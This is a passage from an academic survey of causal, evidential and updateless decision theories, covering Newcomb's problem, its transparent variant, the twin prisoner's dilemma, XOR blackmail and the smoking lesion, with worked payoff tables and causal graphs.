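Schwarz's more basic objection is that the required outside cause may not exist. In a causal graph, an intervention is an event distinct from the act, which brings the act about independently of the act's other causes. This differs from the ordinary English sense, in which intervening just means doing something and anyone with a real choice seems able to do it. Whether there is an outside event of the kind the graph requires depends on why the predictor is fallible. In the version of Newcomb's problem behind the $500,000 and $501,000 figures, every agent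 acts on its predisposition and the predictor misreads 1% of them. The predisposition fully determines the choice, so no outside event can change it.

Schwarz argues that the agent still has a decision to make. It lacks only the freedom to make choices that earlier causes don't determine, and philosophers dispute whether that idea makes sense. Almost nobody thinks robots have this freedom, but robots still face decisions. Many people are interested in decision theory because they want to program artificial agents, and a theory that presupposed undetermined choices would not apply to those agents.

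Schwarz's second objection concerns a version in which the outside event does exist. For example, suppose the predictor reads every predisposition correctly, and half of all agents are predisposed to one-box. In 2% of cases, a random electrical fluctuation in the agent's muscles overrides the predisposition and makes the agent take one box or both with equal chance. The predictor is again right 99% of the time. The fluctuations are independent of the predisposition, so they count as interventions in the technical sense. Half of the agents whom a fluctuation pushes into taking one box find the million. Conditioning on the fluctuations therefore gives $500,000 for one box and $501,000 for two, as CDT requires.

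But this calculation gives only the value of choices caused by fluctuations, which are like twitches. Only 2% of the one-boxers took one box because of a fluctuation. The other 98% did so because of their predisposition, and every one of them found the million. The agent wanted to know how good a decision would be, but it can't decide to have a twitch, and twitches don't respond to what it believes or wants.

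Moving the random event from the muscles to the brain doesn't obviously help. The event breaks the correlation only if it is independent of the agent's predisposition, but to count as the agent's own decision, it should reflect the agent's beliefs and desires, which are the sort of thing a good predictor studies.

A defender of the "do" formula can give up the claim that interventions really occur. As Stern notes, Pearl's formula can express a special way of *supposing* that the agent takes one box, without conditioning on any event that makes it do so. A robot's programmer can make it suppose things this way whether or not anything outside the graph could move its arm. This answers both objections, but it means abandoning Meek and Glymour's claim that the two camps disagree only about causes, because two people can agree on every arrow in the graph and still disagree about how to suppose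 an act while deliberating.

### Can CDT do without interventions?

Conditioning on interventions can go wrong even when they are available. Schwarz credits this point to a 2017 paper by Stern. Suppose an agent is wondering whether to smoke, and smoking has no effect on cancer. The agent gives equal credence to two hypotheses. On one, an intervention to smoke and a case of cancer each have a 90% chance, and on the other each has a 10% chance. The two are independent on both hypotheses. The agent's overall credence in cancer starts at 50%. But an intervention to smoke is evidence for the first hypothesis and raises its probability to 90%, so the probability of cancer becomes

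0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

An agent who conditions on intervening would avoid smoking because of a correlation that it knows to be causally irrelevant.

Stern's remedy is to calculate an act's expected utility under each causal hypothesis, then average the results using the agent's credences *before* it supposes the act. The probability of cancer is then 50% whatever the agent does. Schwarz noticed that this averaging may be enough without interventions. If we treat "the opaque box is full" and "the opaque box is empty" as two causal hypotheses, two-boxing yields $1,000 more under each, even if the act is an ordinary event with ordinary causes. This is essentially the version of CDT that David Lewis and Brian Skyrms developed in the early 1980s, which doesn't use interventions.

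Schwarz partly withdrew the suggestion in *IDT again*, after talking to Stern. Standard causal models must satisfy a minimality condition, which forbids arrows that make no difference to any probability. If a hypothesis assigns probability 1 to the box being full, the box is presumably full whatever the predictor forecast, so the arrow from prediction to contents makes no difference. The arrow can stay only if a single hypothesis allows for both a full and an empty box, and then choice and contents are correlated again. Removing that correlation would require an intervention, and an agent who expects the predictor to have foreseen whatever it decides can hardly regard its decision as an intervention.

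Schwarz's second thoughts are a problem for anyone who wants to take the hypotheses for CDT from standard causal models. Lewis's own theory seems unharmed, since it needs only a list of the ways things outside the agent's influence might be. A two-boxer can therefore admit that the choice is not an intervention in the technical sense. But the two-boxer still has to defend keeping the agent's credences about what is in the box the same whether we suppose that the agent takes one box or both, even though the agent's choice would be evidence about the contents.

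### The deliberator's point of view

One defence appeals to what it is like to choose. Stern arrives at it through choices that philosophers call "exotic", in which the agent already has evidence about the outcome. In one example, a burglar will rob one of the 1,000 houses in a neighbourhood, picked at random with a die, and will break down the front door if it is still standing. A resident looks into an infallible crystal ball and sees that their front door will be down tomorrow morning. The question is whether the resident should kick it down now, which would leave them with a sore foot.

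If only the burglar or the resident could break the door, a resident who doesn't kick it can be certain of a burglary. If the resident does kick it, the kick explains the broken door, and the chance of a burglary is back to 1 in 1,000. This is true even if the kick is an intervention. But kicking the door has no influence on the burglar's die, so CDT ought to recommend against it. Treating the kick as an intervention is not enough to get that recommendation, because the kick and the burglary have a common effect, the broken door, which the resident already knows about.

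Stern's solution is to treat the evidence as an intervention too. The resident should calculate as if something independent of both the kick and the burglar will bring the door down. The chance of a burglary is then 1 in 1,000 whether or not the resident kicks the door, and kicking only hurts. The resident has no reason to believe this will happen, so the procedure needs a justification.

Stern draws on an idea that Frank Ramsey put forward in 1929. An observer can treat someone's choice as a sign of what has already happened, but Ramsey thought that for the person deliberating, the choice is irrelevant to the past and affects only the probability of the future. Stern extends this to everything the agent takes as settled, including what a crystal ball has shown. On this view, a genuine choice has to be independent of its potential causes in the model and of whatever the agent already has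 evidence about. While deliberating, the agent sets aside any possibility in which its choice lacks this independence, however likely it is.

Schwarz's robots could deliberate in Ramsey's way. The requirement is about which possibilities to consult when choosing, and a machine can consult some possibilities and leave out others even if every one of its acts has a sufficient cause. It doesn't need random noise in its limbs to do this.

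But in Newcomb's problem, the agent would have to set aside every possibility where its choice and the prediction have a common cause. Those possibilities account for nearly all of the predictor's success, and a one-boxer will want to know why a rational agent should disregard them. It isn't enough to answer that the agent would otherwise have no genuine choice. Stern's own dissertation argues that someone facing a perfect predictor still has a decision to make, because they don't yet know what they will do, even though they know they can't intervene. The later paper identifies a conception of choice that would support CDT's advice, but it doesn't try to settle whether CDT is correct. Someone who already favours one-boxing can reject both the conception and the advice.

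### Spohn's reflexive models

Wolfgang Spohn had a different reason for leaving out the causes of an act. In 1977 he argued that an agent's decision model should not assign probabilities to the acts the agent is choosing between, because predicting its own act doesn't help it decide what to do. In a causal graph, an arrow into a variable requires a rule that gives the variable's probabilities. An act without probabilities therefore has no arrows leading into it, just as if someone had intervened on it. For about three decades Spohn held that this meant one should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012), he keeps the principle but argues that causal decision theorists should take only one box.

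The ordinary graph of Newcomb's problem has three variables, with arrows from the act and the prediction to the money and none between the act and the prediction. Spohn calls a model "reflexive" if it also includes the agent's decision situation, which causes the act. By "decision situation" he means the whole set of beliefs and desires that results in an intention.

There are two ways of adding it. In Eells's version, the common cause is an unknown factor behind both the prediction and the decision situation, which then causes the act:

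prediction ← unknown factor → decision situation → act

As in the tickle defence, an agent who knows its own decision situation learns nothing more from its act, so it has no reason to leave the $1,000 behind. Spohn suggests that the decision situation itself is the common cause:

prediction ← decision situation → act

If deciding to take one box leads the predictor to put the million in, the agent should decide to take one box and then do so.

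Spohn's model for this is Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle of 1983. A scientist offers $10,000 to anyone who, by midnight, intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin causes a few hours of illness, and a brain scanner checks the intention. Nobody has to drink the toxin to keep the money, so by noon there is no reason to drink it, and someone who foresees this will struggle to form the intention. Spohn replies that the scientist is asking for an early decision. A decision before midnight causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking, and $10,000 is worth a few hours of illness. So the rational agent decides to drink the toxin, refuses to reconsider, and drinks it at noon.

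To keep his principle about acts, Spohn has to turn the reflexive graph back into an ordinary one. He first removes the decision situation, adding arrows to preserve the correlations it produced, and then deletes every arrow leading into the act. When a common cause is removed from a graph, the new arrow between its two effects normally runs from the earlier to the later. In Newcomb's problem it would run from prediction to act, and the second step would delete it, leaving the familiar graph in which two-boxing is the better choice. Spohn instead stipulates that the arrow runs from act to prediction, backwards in time, so it survives the deletion and one-boxing is the better choice. He calls it a "shadow arrow", which represents the hidden common cause, not backward causation.

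The argument depends on that stipulation, which Spohn defends as consistent. If the predictor read the agent's decision *after* the act, then under the normal rule an arrow would run from act to prediction and would remain, and he thinks the timing should make no difference. But deleting the arrow in both cases would be equally consistent. An ordinary intervention on the act in the reflexive graph does this, because it separates the act from the decision situation no matter when the predictor reads the decision. Spohn objects that the graph would then lose the information about the common cause. But CDT discards the same kind of information in the smoking case, and Spohn agrees that someone with a gene for both smoking and cancer may as well smoke. He must therefore think that a common cause deserves different treatment when it is the agent's own decision.

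The dispute is easier to see without the shadow arrow. Keep the numbers from the predisposition graph, with the decision situation in place of the predisposition. Two interventions are possible in Spohn's reflexive graph:

| What the intervention sets | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| The decision situation | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| The act | $500,000 | $501,000 |

Both rows are ordinary causal calculations. The first favours one-boxing because the decision situation influences the prediction, and the second favours two-boxing because the act doesn't influence it. So CDT can recommend either choice in the same causal graph, depending on which variable it treats as chosen.

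In the toxin puzzle, Spohn has a good case that the agent's decision causes the reward. The scientist pays for the intention to drink the toxin, and the agent hears the offer early enough to form that intention before the scan. A sceptic could still doubt that anyone can refuse to reconsider at noon, but if someone manages it, that person's choice causes the reward.

In Newcomb's problem, the agent may first hear about the boxes after the predictor has made the prediction. Spohn concedes that this may be the "weak part" of his account. He suggests that a rational agent was committed to one-boxing all along and discovers this by deliberating, much as people have long believed that there are no polar bears in Africa without ever considering the question. Some agents may well be like this. But if the commitment existed before the agent heard of the boxes, it is hard to see when the agent chose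 it. It looks more like the predisposition in the earlier graph, which the agent's present deliberation expresses but can't change.

In Spohn's variant of the smoking story, the *desire* to smoke causes cancer by some route that doesn't involve smoking. Spohn argues that a rational person who knows this won't smoke, because they shouldn't even have the desire. This is good advice for someone who can still control what they want, but abstaining doesn't protect a person who already has the desire and can't get rid of it. Likewise, an agent who is already inclined to take both boxes when it reaches them can't change what the predictor saw.

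Spohn could reply that it is wrong to treat the agent's frame of mind as given while the agent is still deciding. In his model, the agent knows its own decision situation with certainty. By Eells's reasoning, the act would then provide no evidence about the prediction in Spohn's graph either. Spohn removes this certainty before calculating because he holds that it plays no part in determining the best act. Removing it is reasonable if the agent is settling its decision situation by deliberating, but that doesn't show that the agent could have settled it in time to influence the predictor.

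The intervention could set the agent's whole policy instead of a single decision. It could also impose a decision theory on an entire population, for instance through education, as in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026).

### When the past has settled the act

If determinism is true, the laws of nature and the state of the world yesterday settle everything the agent does. Supposing that it does something else means supposing that the past was different, that the laws were different, or that something impossible happened. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, discusses a bet devised by Arif Ahmed that makes the difference matter. An agent who is certain of determinism can raise its arm or not. The payoff depends on whether yesterday's state of the world, together with the actual laws, made it inevitable that the arm would stay down:

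| | Past settled that the arm stays down | Past did not settle this |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the arm | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| Leave it down | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

Raising the arm is $9 better in each column, and nothing the agent does now can affect yesterday, so CDT in its usual form favours raising it. But the agent knows that everyone who raises an arm ends up in the right-hand column and loses $1, while everyone who leaves it down wins $1. The "do" calculation is problematic because it gives weight to winning $10, an outcome the agent is certain can't occur.

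Lewis's account of "what would have happened if" keeps the past as it was and allows a small "miracle", a local violation of the laws, just before the act. This leads to the bad advice about Ahmed's bet. Other philosophers keep the laws and let the past differ slightly. Their approach gives the right advice about Ahmed's bet, but Kment constructs a similar bet about the laws for which it gives the wrong advice.

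Kment proposes holding fixed everything the decision doesn't causally affect, including the past and the laws, and evaluating each option on the assumption that it is compatible with those facts. If raising the arm is compatible with them, the past did not settle that the arm would stay down, so raising it loses $1. By the same reasoning, leaving it down wins $1.

In Newcomb's problem, Kment's view gives EDT's advice to some agents and CDT's to others. If an agent is certain that the past and the laws have settled its choice, assuming that one-boxing is compatible with them amounts to assuming that it one-boxes. One-boxing then has an expected value of $990,000, and two-boxing $11,000. If the agent is certain that they have not settled its choice, it already knows that both options are compatible with them, so the assumption adds no information. If it also thinks the box is as likely to be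 full as empty, the expected values are $500,000 for one-boxing and $501,000 for two-boxing. Kment and Stern therefore disagree about the predictor whose 5% error rate has no hidden explanation. Stern recommends taking one box because the agent can't intervene, whereas Kment's view recommends taking both if the agent is certain that nothing has settled its act.

James Joyce, a causal decision theorist, thinks that an agent isn't really facing a choice if the past has already determined what it will do. In a version of the bet where the agent is confident but not certain that determinism is true, Joyce would have it consider only the cases in which determinism is false, and so raise its arm. Kment replies that the past might determine an act *by* determining that the agent will make a genuine decision to perform it. This reply fits Schwarz's robots, which decide through the same processes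 that determine what they do.

Kment acknowledges that his view has an odd consequence. An agent who is certain that the past gave its act a 99.99% chance should take both boxes, but an agent who is certain that the past fully determined its act should take only one. Kment explains that the relevant credence, which is how likely the agent thinks the box is to be full *assuming that the option is compatible with the facts*, changes just as abruptly.

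The jump matters less for an agent who is unsure about determinism, because Kment's formula then gives a weighted average of the two sets of figures. Suppose the agent thinks itself equally likely to take one box or two, and the predictor equally accurate, whether or not determinism is true. One-boxing then ranks higher if the agent's credence in determinism exceeds 2/981, or about 0.2%. On Kment's view, two-boxing is therefore rational only for agents who are almost certain that the past did not determine their choice.

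## Which part of the agent does each theory treat as the thing chosen?

In Spohn's graph, CDT recommends taking one box if the agent sets its decision situation, and taking both if the agent sets only its act. MacDermott and colleagues use a similar distinction to define decision theories. They add the agent's policy to the graph of each problem, and define a theory by whether it evaluates acts or policies and by how it determines what would follow from them.

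### A graph with the policy in it

An ordinary causal graph has a probability rule for each variable, but the rules don't appear in the diagram. A mechanised causal graph adds each rule as a variable, called a mechanism. The mechanism is a direct cause of the ordinary variable and determines the probability of each of its values, given the variable's other direct causes. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule. A policy is the full set of an agent's decision rules, so if the agent makes only one decision, its policy is that decision's rule.

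For Newcomb's problem the graph looks like this, without the payoff's mechanism, which plays no part:

```
      policy  --------->  prediction rule
        |                       |
        v                       v
      choice               prediction
          \                   /
           v                 v
                 payoff
```

The policy replaces the predisposition in the earlier graph. Under the prediction rule, a one-box forecast has a 99% chance if the policy is to take one box and a 1% chance if it is to take both. As before, there is no arrow between the choice and the prediction.

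The technique comes from *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox, Everitt and colleagues, 2023). In games, a player's decision rule has causes of its own. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, give the example of a worker who wants a job and can first go to university, at some personal sacrifice. The firm can see the worker's education but not whether the worker is lazy. The worker's best rule depends on the firm's hiring rule, so the graph has an arrow from the firm's rule to the worker's. The effect of an intervention therefore depends on its timing. Suppose someone forces the firm to hire every applicant. Workers who hear of this before choosing their policies have no reason to go to university, while those who have already settled their policies still follow them. In the Newcomb graph, by contrast, no arrow leads into the policy.

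### Transparent boxes and identical twins

MacDermott and colleagues test the theories on two further problems. One is transparent Newcomb, in which the agent sees what is in both boxes before choosing. The predictor has put the million in the second box if and only if it forecast that the agent would take only that box *on seeing the million there*. If it forecast the act itself instead of this response, some policies would produce a contradiction. The graph is the same as before, with an added arrow from prediction to choice because the agent sees the result of the prediction.

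In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two agents with identical source code each decide whether to cooperate or defect. Each knows that the code will compile into the same policy on both machines, but can find out what that policy does only by deciding. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, an Oxford thesis, uses these payoffs for the agent:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
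|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

These are the amounts in Newcomb's problem, with the twin in the predictor's place. David Lewis argued in 1979 that the two problems have the same structure, since you can predict what someone will do by putting a replica of them in the same situation and watching.

### Six theories and their verdicts

The taxonomy classifies theories by how they calculate and how they treat observations. Evidential theories condition, while causal theories intervene in an ordinary physical graph. Functional theories also intervene, but in a graph whose arrows can represent logical dependence, such as the dependence of one twin's policy on what the other's identical code computes. Updateful theories evaluate acts given what the agent has seen, whereas updateless theories evaluate policies without using those observations.

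With A for the act, Π for the policy, O for the observation and U for the payoff, the six quantities to maximise are:

- EDT: E[U | A = a, O = o]
- CDT: E[U | do(A = a), O = o]
- Updateful FDT: E[U | do(A = a), O = o], in a logical graph
- Updateless EDT: E[U | Π = π]
- Updateless CDT: E[U | do(Π = π)]
- FDT: E[U | do(Π = π)], in a logical graph

On this reading, FDT is updateless CDT with a different notion of causation. An earlier informal scheme by Scott Garrabrant had eight positions because it also divided evidential theories by whether the agent chooses for itself alone or for all agents like it. MacDermott and colleagues drop that division, since evidence about what one of these agents does is also evidence about what the others do.

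| | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both | Both | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | One box | Both | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

In Newcomb's problem, only CDT takes both boxes. CDT and EDT treat the policy here just as they treated the predisposition in the earlier graph. The updateless theories evaluate the policy itself. Because nothing in the graph causes the policy, conditioning on it and intervening on it give the same expected payoffs, $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both. Updateful FDT requires changing the graph. MacDermott and colleagues suggest reversing the arrow between policy and act, on the grounds that choosing an act logically affects one's decision rule. Intervening on the act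 then affects the forecast through the policy.

In transparent Newcomb, all three updateful theories take both boxes. An agent that sees the million already knows what the predictor did, so its act can't reveal or determine anything more about the contents. Taking both is worth $1,001,000 and taking one is worth $1,000,000. The updateless theories instead compare the four available policies as they stood before the agent saw anything:

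| On seeing the million | On seeing an empty box | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| One box | Both | 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010 |
| One box | One box | 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000 |
| Both | Both | 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000 |
| Both | One box | 0.99 × $0 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $10,010 |

An agent with the best of these policies knowingly gives up $1,000 whenever it sees the million, which happens 99% of the time. An agent that follows CDT or EDT never gives up the $1,000, but it sees the million only 1% of the time.

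A follower of CDT or EDT who could bind itself before the forecast would do so, because this raises its expected payoff from $11,000 to $990,010. Under updateless theories, an agent should act as it would have bound itself to act, even if it never had the chance to do so. MacDermott and colleagues point out that a CDT or EDT agent would need to make two changes to do this. It has to evaluate policies instead of acts, and it has to stop conditioning on what it sees. If it makes only the first change, it still takes both boxes, because given that the million is there, a policy of taking both on seeing it is worth $1,001,000 and a policy of taking one is worth $1,000,000.

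*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives a case where the first change alone does make a difference. Its agents act repeatedly and always condition on the past. EDT then splits into two theories, because the agent can treat either its next act or its whole future policy as evidence. Suppose a parasite makes people want to pet cats, and someone plans to pet a kitten tomorrow. The plan is evidence of infection today if the whole policy counts as evidence, but not if only the next act does. CDT doesn't split, because intervening on tomorrow's act gives no evidence about today's infection.

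EDT's row in the table is odd because a follower of EDT takes one box if it can't see inside, but would take both if it could, whatever it saw. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) discusses a similar argument by John Pollock. Suppose the predictor bases its prediction on a gene, and a test can show the agent which variant it has. Pollock thinks everyone would agree on taking both boxes after either result, and infers that the agent should take both without the test. Arif Ahmed replies that learning the result changes the problem, because the act is a symptom of what is in the box only until the agent knows what is there. Ahmed's position is consistent, but it means giving up the principle, which many people find compelling, that an option is best now if it would be best whatever one might learn.

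In the twin dilemma, the agent observes nothing relevant before acting, so being updateless makes no difference. Both evidential theories recommend cooperating, because cooperation indicates that the twin cooperates too. They compare $1,000,000 for cooperating with $1,000 for defecting. CDT recommends defecting, because the agent can't affect what the twin does and defection is worth $1,000 more either way. Updateless CDT recommends defecting for the same reason, since changing the policy on one machine doesn't change it on the other. In the functional theories' graph, changing the agent's policy also changes the twin's, so these theories recommend cooperating.

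EDT and updateful FDT give the same verdicts in the table, but they differ on "XOR blackmail", a problem introduced in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015). In Barnett's version, termites may have done $1,000,000 of damage to the agent's house. An honest psychologist who never errs finds out whether they have, and predicts whether the agent would pay $1,000 on receiving a certain letter. The psychologist sends the letter only if there are no termites and the agent will pay, or there are termites and the agent won't. When the letter arrives, EDT recommends paying, because payment would mean there are no termites. Updateful FDT recommends refusing, because nothing the agent computes affects termites. Updateless EDT also recommends refusing. If the chance of termites is *t*, a policy of refusing loses *t* × $1,000,000 on average, and a policy of paying loses (1 −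 *t*) × $1,000 more. EDT goes wrong by relying on a correlation between paying and having no termites that exists only among people who have received the letter.

### Two ways of changing a policy

Updateless CDT and FDT use the same formula, so their disagreement about the twins must come from the graph. MacDermott and colleagues say that a causal model has to specify how to measure each variable and how to intervene on it. Both are usually obvious for a prediction or a payoff, but "changing my policy" has at least two meanings when a machine compiles the policy from source code.

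It can mean changing the compiled program on the agent's own machine. The source code is then a common cause of two separate policies, and changing one leaves the other as it was:

agent's policy ← source code → twin's policy

Or it can mean changing what the code compiles into wherever anyone compiles it. Any such change to the agent's policy also changes the twin's:

agent's policy → twin's policy

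A technician could make the physical change by editing one machine, but the logical change is impossible because no one can alter what a program computes without altering the program.

A technician could also edit the source code before either machine compiles it. This ordinary physical intervention would change both agents' policies, and the better edit would make both agents cooperate. So an agent that regards itself as choosing its source code can have a causal reason to cooperate.

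### Barnett's policy-based causal decision theory

Barnett defends a theory of this kind. It uses the formula of updateless CDT, which calculates the expected payoff of each act under an intervention that makes the agent *the kind of agent that performs this act in this problem*. Like Spohn's theory, it counts as causal but recommends one-boxing. Barnett also identifies the policy node with the earliest physical thing that faithfully implements the agent's decision procedure. For a computer program, this is the original source code, even if that code was only notes on a napkin.

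This makes the verdict on the twins depend on their history. In one of Barnett's stories, a professor writes an exact decision algorithm on a whiteboard, and two students each build an agent from it. The writing on the board is the policy node, and it causes the behaviour of both agents, so they should cooperate. In the other story, the professor writes only an instruction for each student to design an agent that uses their favourite decision theory. The students don't communicate but happen to write the same algorithm. Each agent's policy node is its own student's design, and neither design affects the other, so the agents should defect.

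Both pairs of agents run identical algorithms and know it. With Barnett's payoffs, the pair in the first story get $1,000,000 each and the pair in the second get $1,000 each. Under FDT, both pairs would cooperate. Anyone who thinks cooperation is also rational in the second story will need to justify it by either evidence or logical dependence, because the two agents in that story don't descend from a shared earlier version of the procedure.

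A dispute over "retro blackmail" is also about where to place the policy node. A researcher who has a copy of a wealthy AI's original code can release a virus that would do $150 of damage to each of them unless the AI pays $100. The researcher will release it only if confident that the AI would pay. Before the researcher decides, the AI can rewrite itself so that it always refuses. Soares and Fallenstein argue that even a policy-selecting version of CDT would not rewrite itself, because the researcher is studying a copy that the rewriting doesn't change. Barnett replies that the relevant policy is the original code, which caused the copy, and that choosing original code that rewrites itself to refuse deters the blackmail.

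But if agents can choose their original source code, why can't they choose something earlier still? In a deterministic world, the initial state of the universe also settles what the agent will do. Barnett excludes that state because it doesn't implement the agent's procedure, and excludes the programmer who wrote the code because the agent has no control over that person. But it is almost as strange to say that agents control code that existed before their first thought. Barnett also admits that the boundary looks "worryingly arbitrary" in the smoking case. If a lesion that inclines people to smoke counts as part of their policy, the theory advises them not to smoke, which Barnett considers irrational.

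A modeller also has to decide which past acts belong to the policy. In an example that Barnett developed from a suggestion by Hilary Greaves, a gym membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to the agent. Anyone who registered in advance last year gets $100 off, but the agent can't remember whether it did. The best plan was to register and then join. Joining now gains the agent $50 if it registered and loses it $50 if it didn't, so if its credence that it registered is *p*, the expected value of joining is $100*p* − $50. It would be foolish to join regardless of *p* just because joining was part of the best plan. Barnett avoids this by counting policies as different only if they differ about the present act. This works, but it limits the principle that an agent should act as it would have committed itself to act.

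Barnett's agents ignore everything they observe between the policy node and the act. Suppose a psychologist tosses a fair coin, asks for $5 if it lands tails, and pays $1,000,000 if it lands heads and the agent would have paid on tails. The coin lands tails. Before the toss, the policy of paying had an expected value of $499,997.50, so Barnett recommends handing over the $5. Barnett concedes having no compelling argument for paying in this case, and appeals to a different case. A driver stranded in the desert, who can't lie convincingly, promises a stranger a reward for a ride home. A driver who follows CDT or EDT knows they won't pay once they are home, so the stranger doesn't believe the promise and leaves them there. A driver who ignores having been rescued will pay, and so gets the ride. This is a reason to want to be such an agent, but a follower of CDT can accept that reason and still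 deny that paying is rational after the rescue.

### What each theory would need to know

Observation is enough for EDT, but CDT needs a trial that assigns acts at random. For updateless CDT, MacDermott and colleagues propose assigning whole decision rules at random. In Newcomb's problem, the experimenter would have to do this before the predictor examines the agents. One-boxers would then average $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000. If the experimenter assigned the rules after the examination, and half of the agents had been one-boxers when examined, one-boxers would average $500,000 and two-boxers $501,000. With the twins, assigning a policy to one machine would favour defection, while assigning source code to both would favour cooperation.

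Applying updateless EDT requires no experiment, but it does require knowing agents' policies, which can be hard to observe. In transparent Newcomb, an agent that finds the second box empty never shows what it would have done if it had seen the million. An investigator would have to read its code or find some other way to learn its policy.

FDT is in a worse position. MacDermott and colleagues say that nobody can yet explain, even in principle, how an agent could discover what depends logically on its policy. They suggest that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute, because the two seem to disagree only about cases such as the smoking lesion, which philosophers doubt are well defined. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) shows how an evidential agent can connect its act with other agents' acts without logical arrows. The agent has several hypotheses about the whole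 world, including itself. Under each hypothesis, the players choose independently given the history. But the agent's own act is evidence about which hypothesis is true, and so about what the others are doing now.

### Does the graph decide between the theories?

Two people can accept the Newcomb graph, with all its probabilities, and still disagree about whether the agent chooses its act or its policy. Barnett argues that choosing an act already amounts to choosing a policy, because a policy is just a list of which act to perform in which problem. That is true in the sense that the act shows what the list contained. But the predictor examined the agent earlier, and it doesn't follow that the agent's present choice made the list what it was then. To treat the policy as something the agent can set, Barnett must also claim that the agent controls its earlier makeup, which the graph can't establish.

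Neal rejects this claim. To Neal, views that place the decision before the prediction, such as Spohn's, seem to contradict the common-sense idea that people can reconsider a view and reach a quite different conclusion. Neal thinks CDT is right about acts in every concrete version of Newcomb's problem. Extremely accurate prediction would require simulating the participant's thoughts, and then CDT can favour taking one box, because the participant might be the simulation. Less accurate prediction could rely on statistics about groups, and then the participant should take both boxes.

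Neal's example of group statistics is a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in their religion, reading and diet, and perhaps in how they tend to choose between the boxes. The predictor is right 80% of the time, and participants don't know how. Suppose the town is half Norwegian, that 80% of the Norwegians take one box and 80% of the Italians take both, and that the predictor simply looks up each participant's church. A participant's upbringing then influences both policy and prediction, but no arrow runs from policy to prediction:

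policy ← upbringing → prediction

This changes the first column of the verdict table. For participants who have no evidence about which group they resemble, conditioning on a policy gives an expected $800,000 for one box and $201,000 for both, so updateless EDT still takes one box. Intervening on the policy gives $500,000 and $501,000, so updateless CDT now takes both. So does FDT, since looking up someone's church doesn't involve computing their decision function. MacDermott and colleagues' verdicts therefore hold if the predictor responds to the policy itself, but Newcomb's story doesn't specify whether it does. The example also counts against substituting updateless EDT for FDT, because they disagree about a case that Neal designed to be feasible with present-day methods.

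*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* allows for both kinds of predictor. In its graph, factors such as age and education influence both the agent's decision theory and the prediction, and another arrow runs from the decision theory to the prediction. Without that arrow, the predictor is like the one who looked only at whether people had studied economics.

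## Can every decision procedure be placed in every problem?

Thought experiments often give an agent some statistics and then ask what each theory recommends. The statistics may be true of people in general but become false if everyone they describe follows one of the theories. The best-known example is the smoking lesion problem. Some people have a lesion that causes both smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Suppose that 20% of people have the lesion. Of these, 90% smoke and 80% get cancer. Of everyone else, 20% smoke and 5% get cancer. A group of 1,000 people then looks like this:

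| | Smokers | Non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
| With the lesion | 180, of whom 144 get cancer | 20, of whom 16 get cancer |
| Without the lesion | 160, of whom 8 get cancer | 640, of whom 32 get cancer |
| All | 340, of whom 152 (45%) get cancer | 660, of whom 48 (7%) get cancer |

Suppose that the pleasure of smoking is worth 10 to everyone and cancer is worth −100. EDT uses the cancer rates in the bottom row, so the expected value of smoking is 10 − 44.7 = −34.7 and that of abstaining is −7.3. EDT therefore favours abstaining. CDT uses the overall cancer rate of 20% for both acts, which gives −10 for smoking and −20 for abstaining, so it favours smoking. Most people think CDT is right, since abstaining gives up a pleasure without preventing cancer.

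Now suppose all 1,000 people follow CDT. They all smoke, and 200 of them get cancer. The rate among smokers is the overall rate, 20%, so smoking is not evidence that a person will get cancer. If all 1,000 follow EDT and trust the table, they all abstain, expecting a cancer rate of 7%, but 200 of them still get cancer. Each gives up 10 because of a correlation that doesn't exist among people who decide as they do.

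The table can be accurate about the general public in both cases. But a follower of either theory needs to know why people with the lesion smoke more before using the table to find out what their own smoking would indicate.

### How does the lesion make people smoke?

The lesion may lead people to smoke by making them want to, as in the version discussed in *The smoking lesion doesn't really distinguish EDT from CDT*, a blog post whose author had used the problem against EDT and later reconsidered. Suppose that 90% of people with the lesion crave cigarettes, as do 20% of the rest. Smoking is worth 10 to people with the craving and nothing to anyone else. Nearly everyone acts on their craving or lack of one, and the few exceptions are unrelated to the lesion.

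The table is then still roughly right, even if everyone follows EDT. But someone who notices the craving already knows that their risk of cancer is about 45%, whether or not they smoke. For that person, smoking is worth −34.7 and abstaining −44.7, so EDT favours smoking. This is the tickle defence, which came up earlier in connection with Fisher's gene. Knowing about the craving "screens off" the act, which means that the act provides no further information about cancer:

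P(cancer | craving and smoking) = P(cancer | craving)

The lesion might instead affect which decision procedure people use. Suppose everyone enjoys smoking equally, but 90% of people with the lesion and 20% of people without it follow CDT, and everyone else follows EDT. If CDT followers smoke and EDT followers abstain, we get the same table again. But someone who knows that they follow EDT already knows that their risk is about 7%, whether or not they smoke. Smoking is then worth 10 − 7.3 = 2.7 to them and abstaining is worth −7.3, so they smoke. Everyone then smokes, and the table is wrong. It can remain accurate only if EDT followers don't know which theory they follow.

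Finally, the lesion might bypass deliberation. Suppose everyone decides not to smoke, but 90% of people with the lesion and 20% of the rest end up smoking anyway. The table is accurate, and people can't improve on it by examining their beliefs and desires. EDT therefore still ranks abstaining above smoking.

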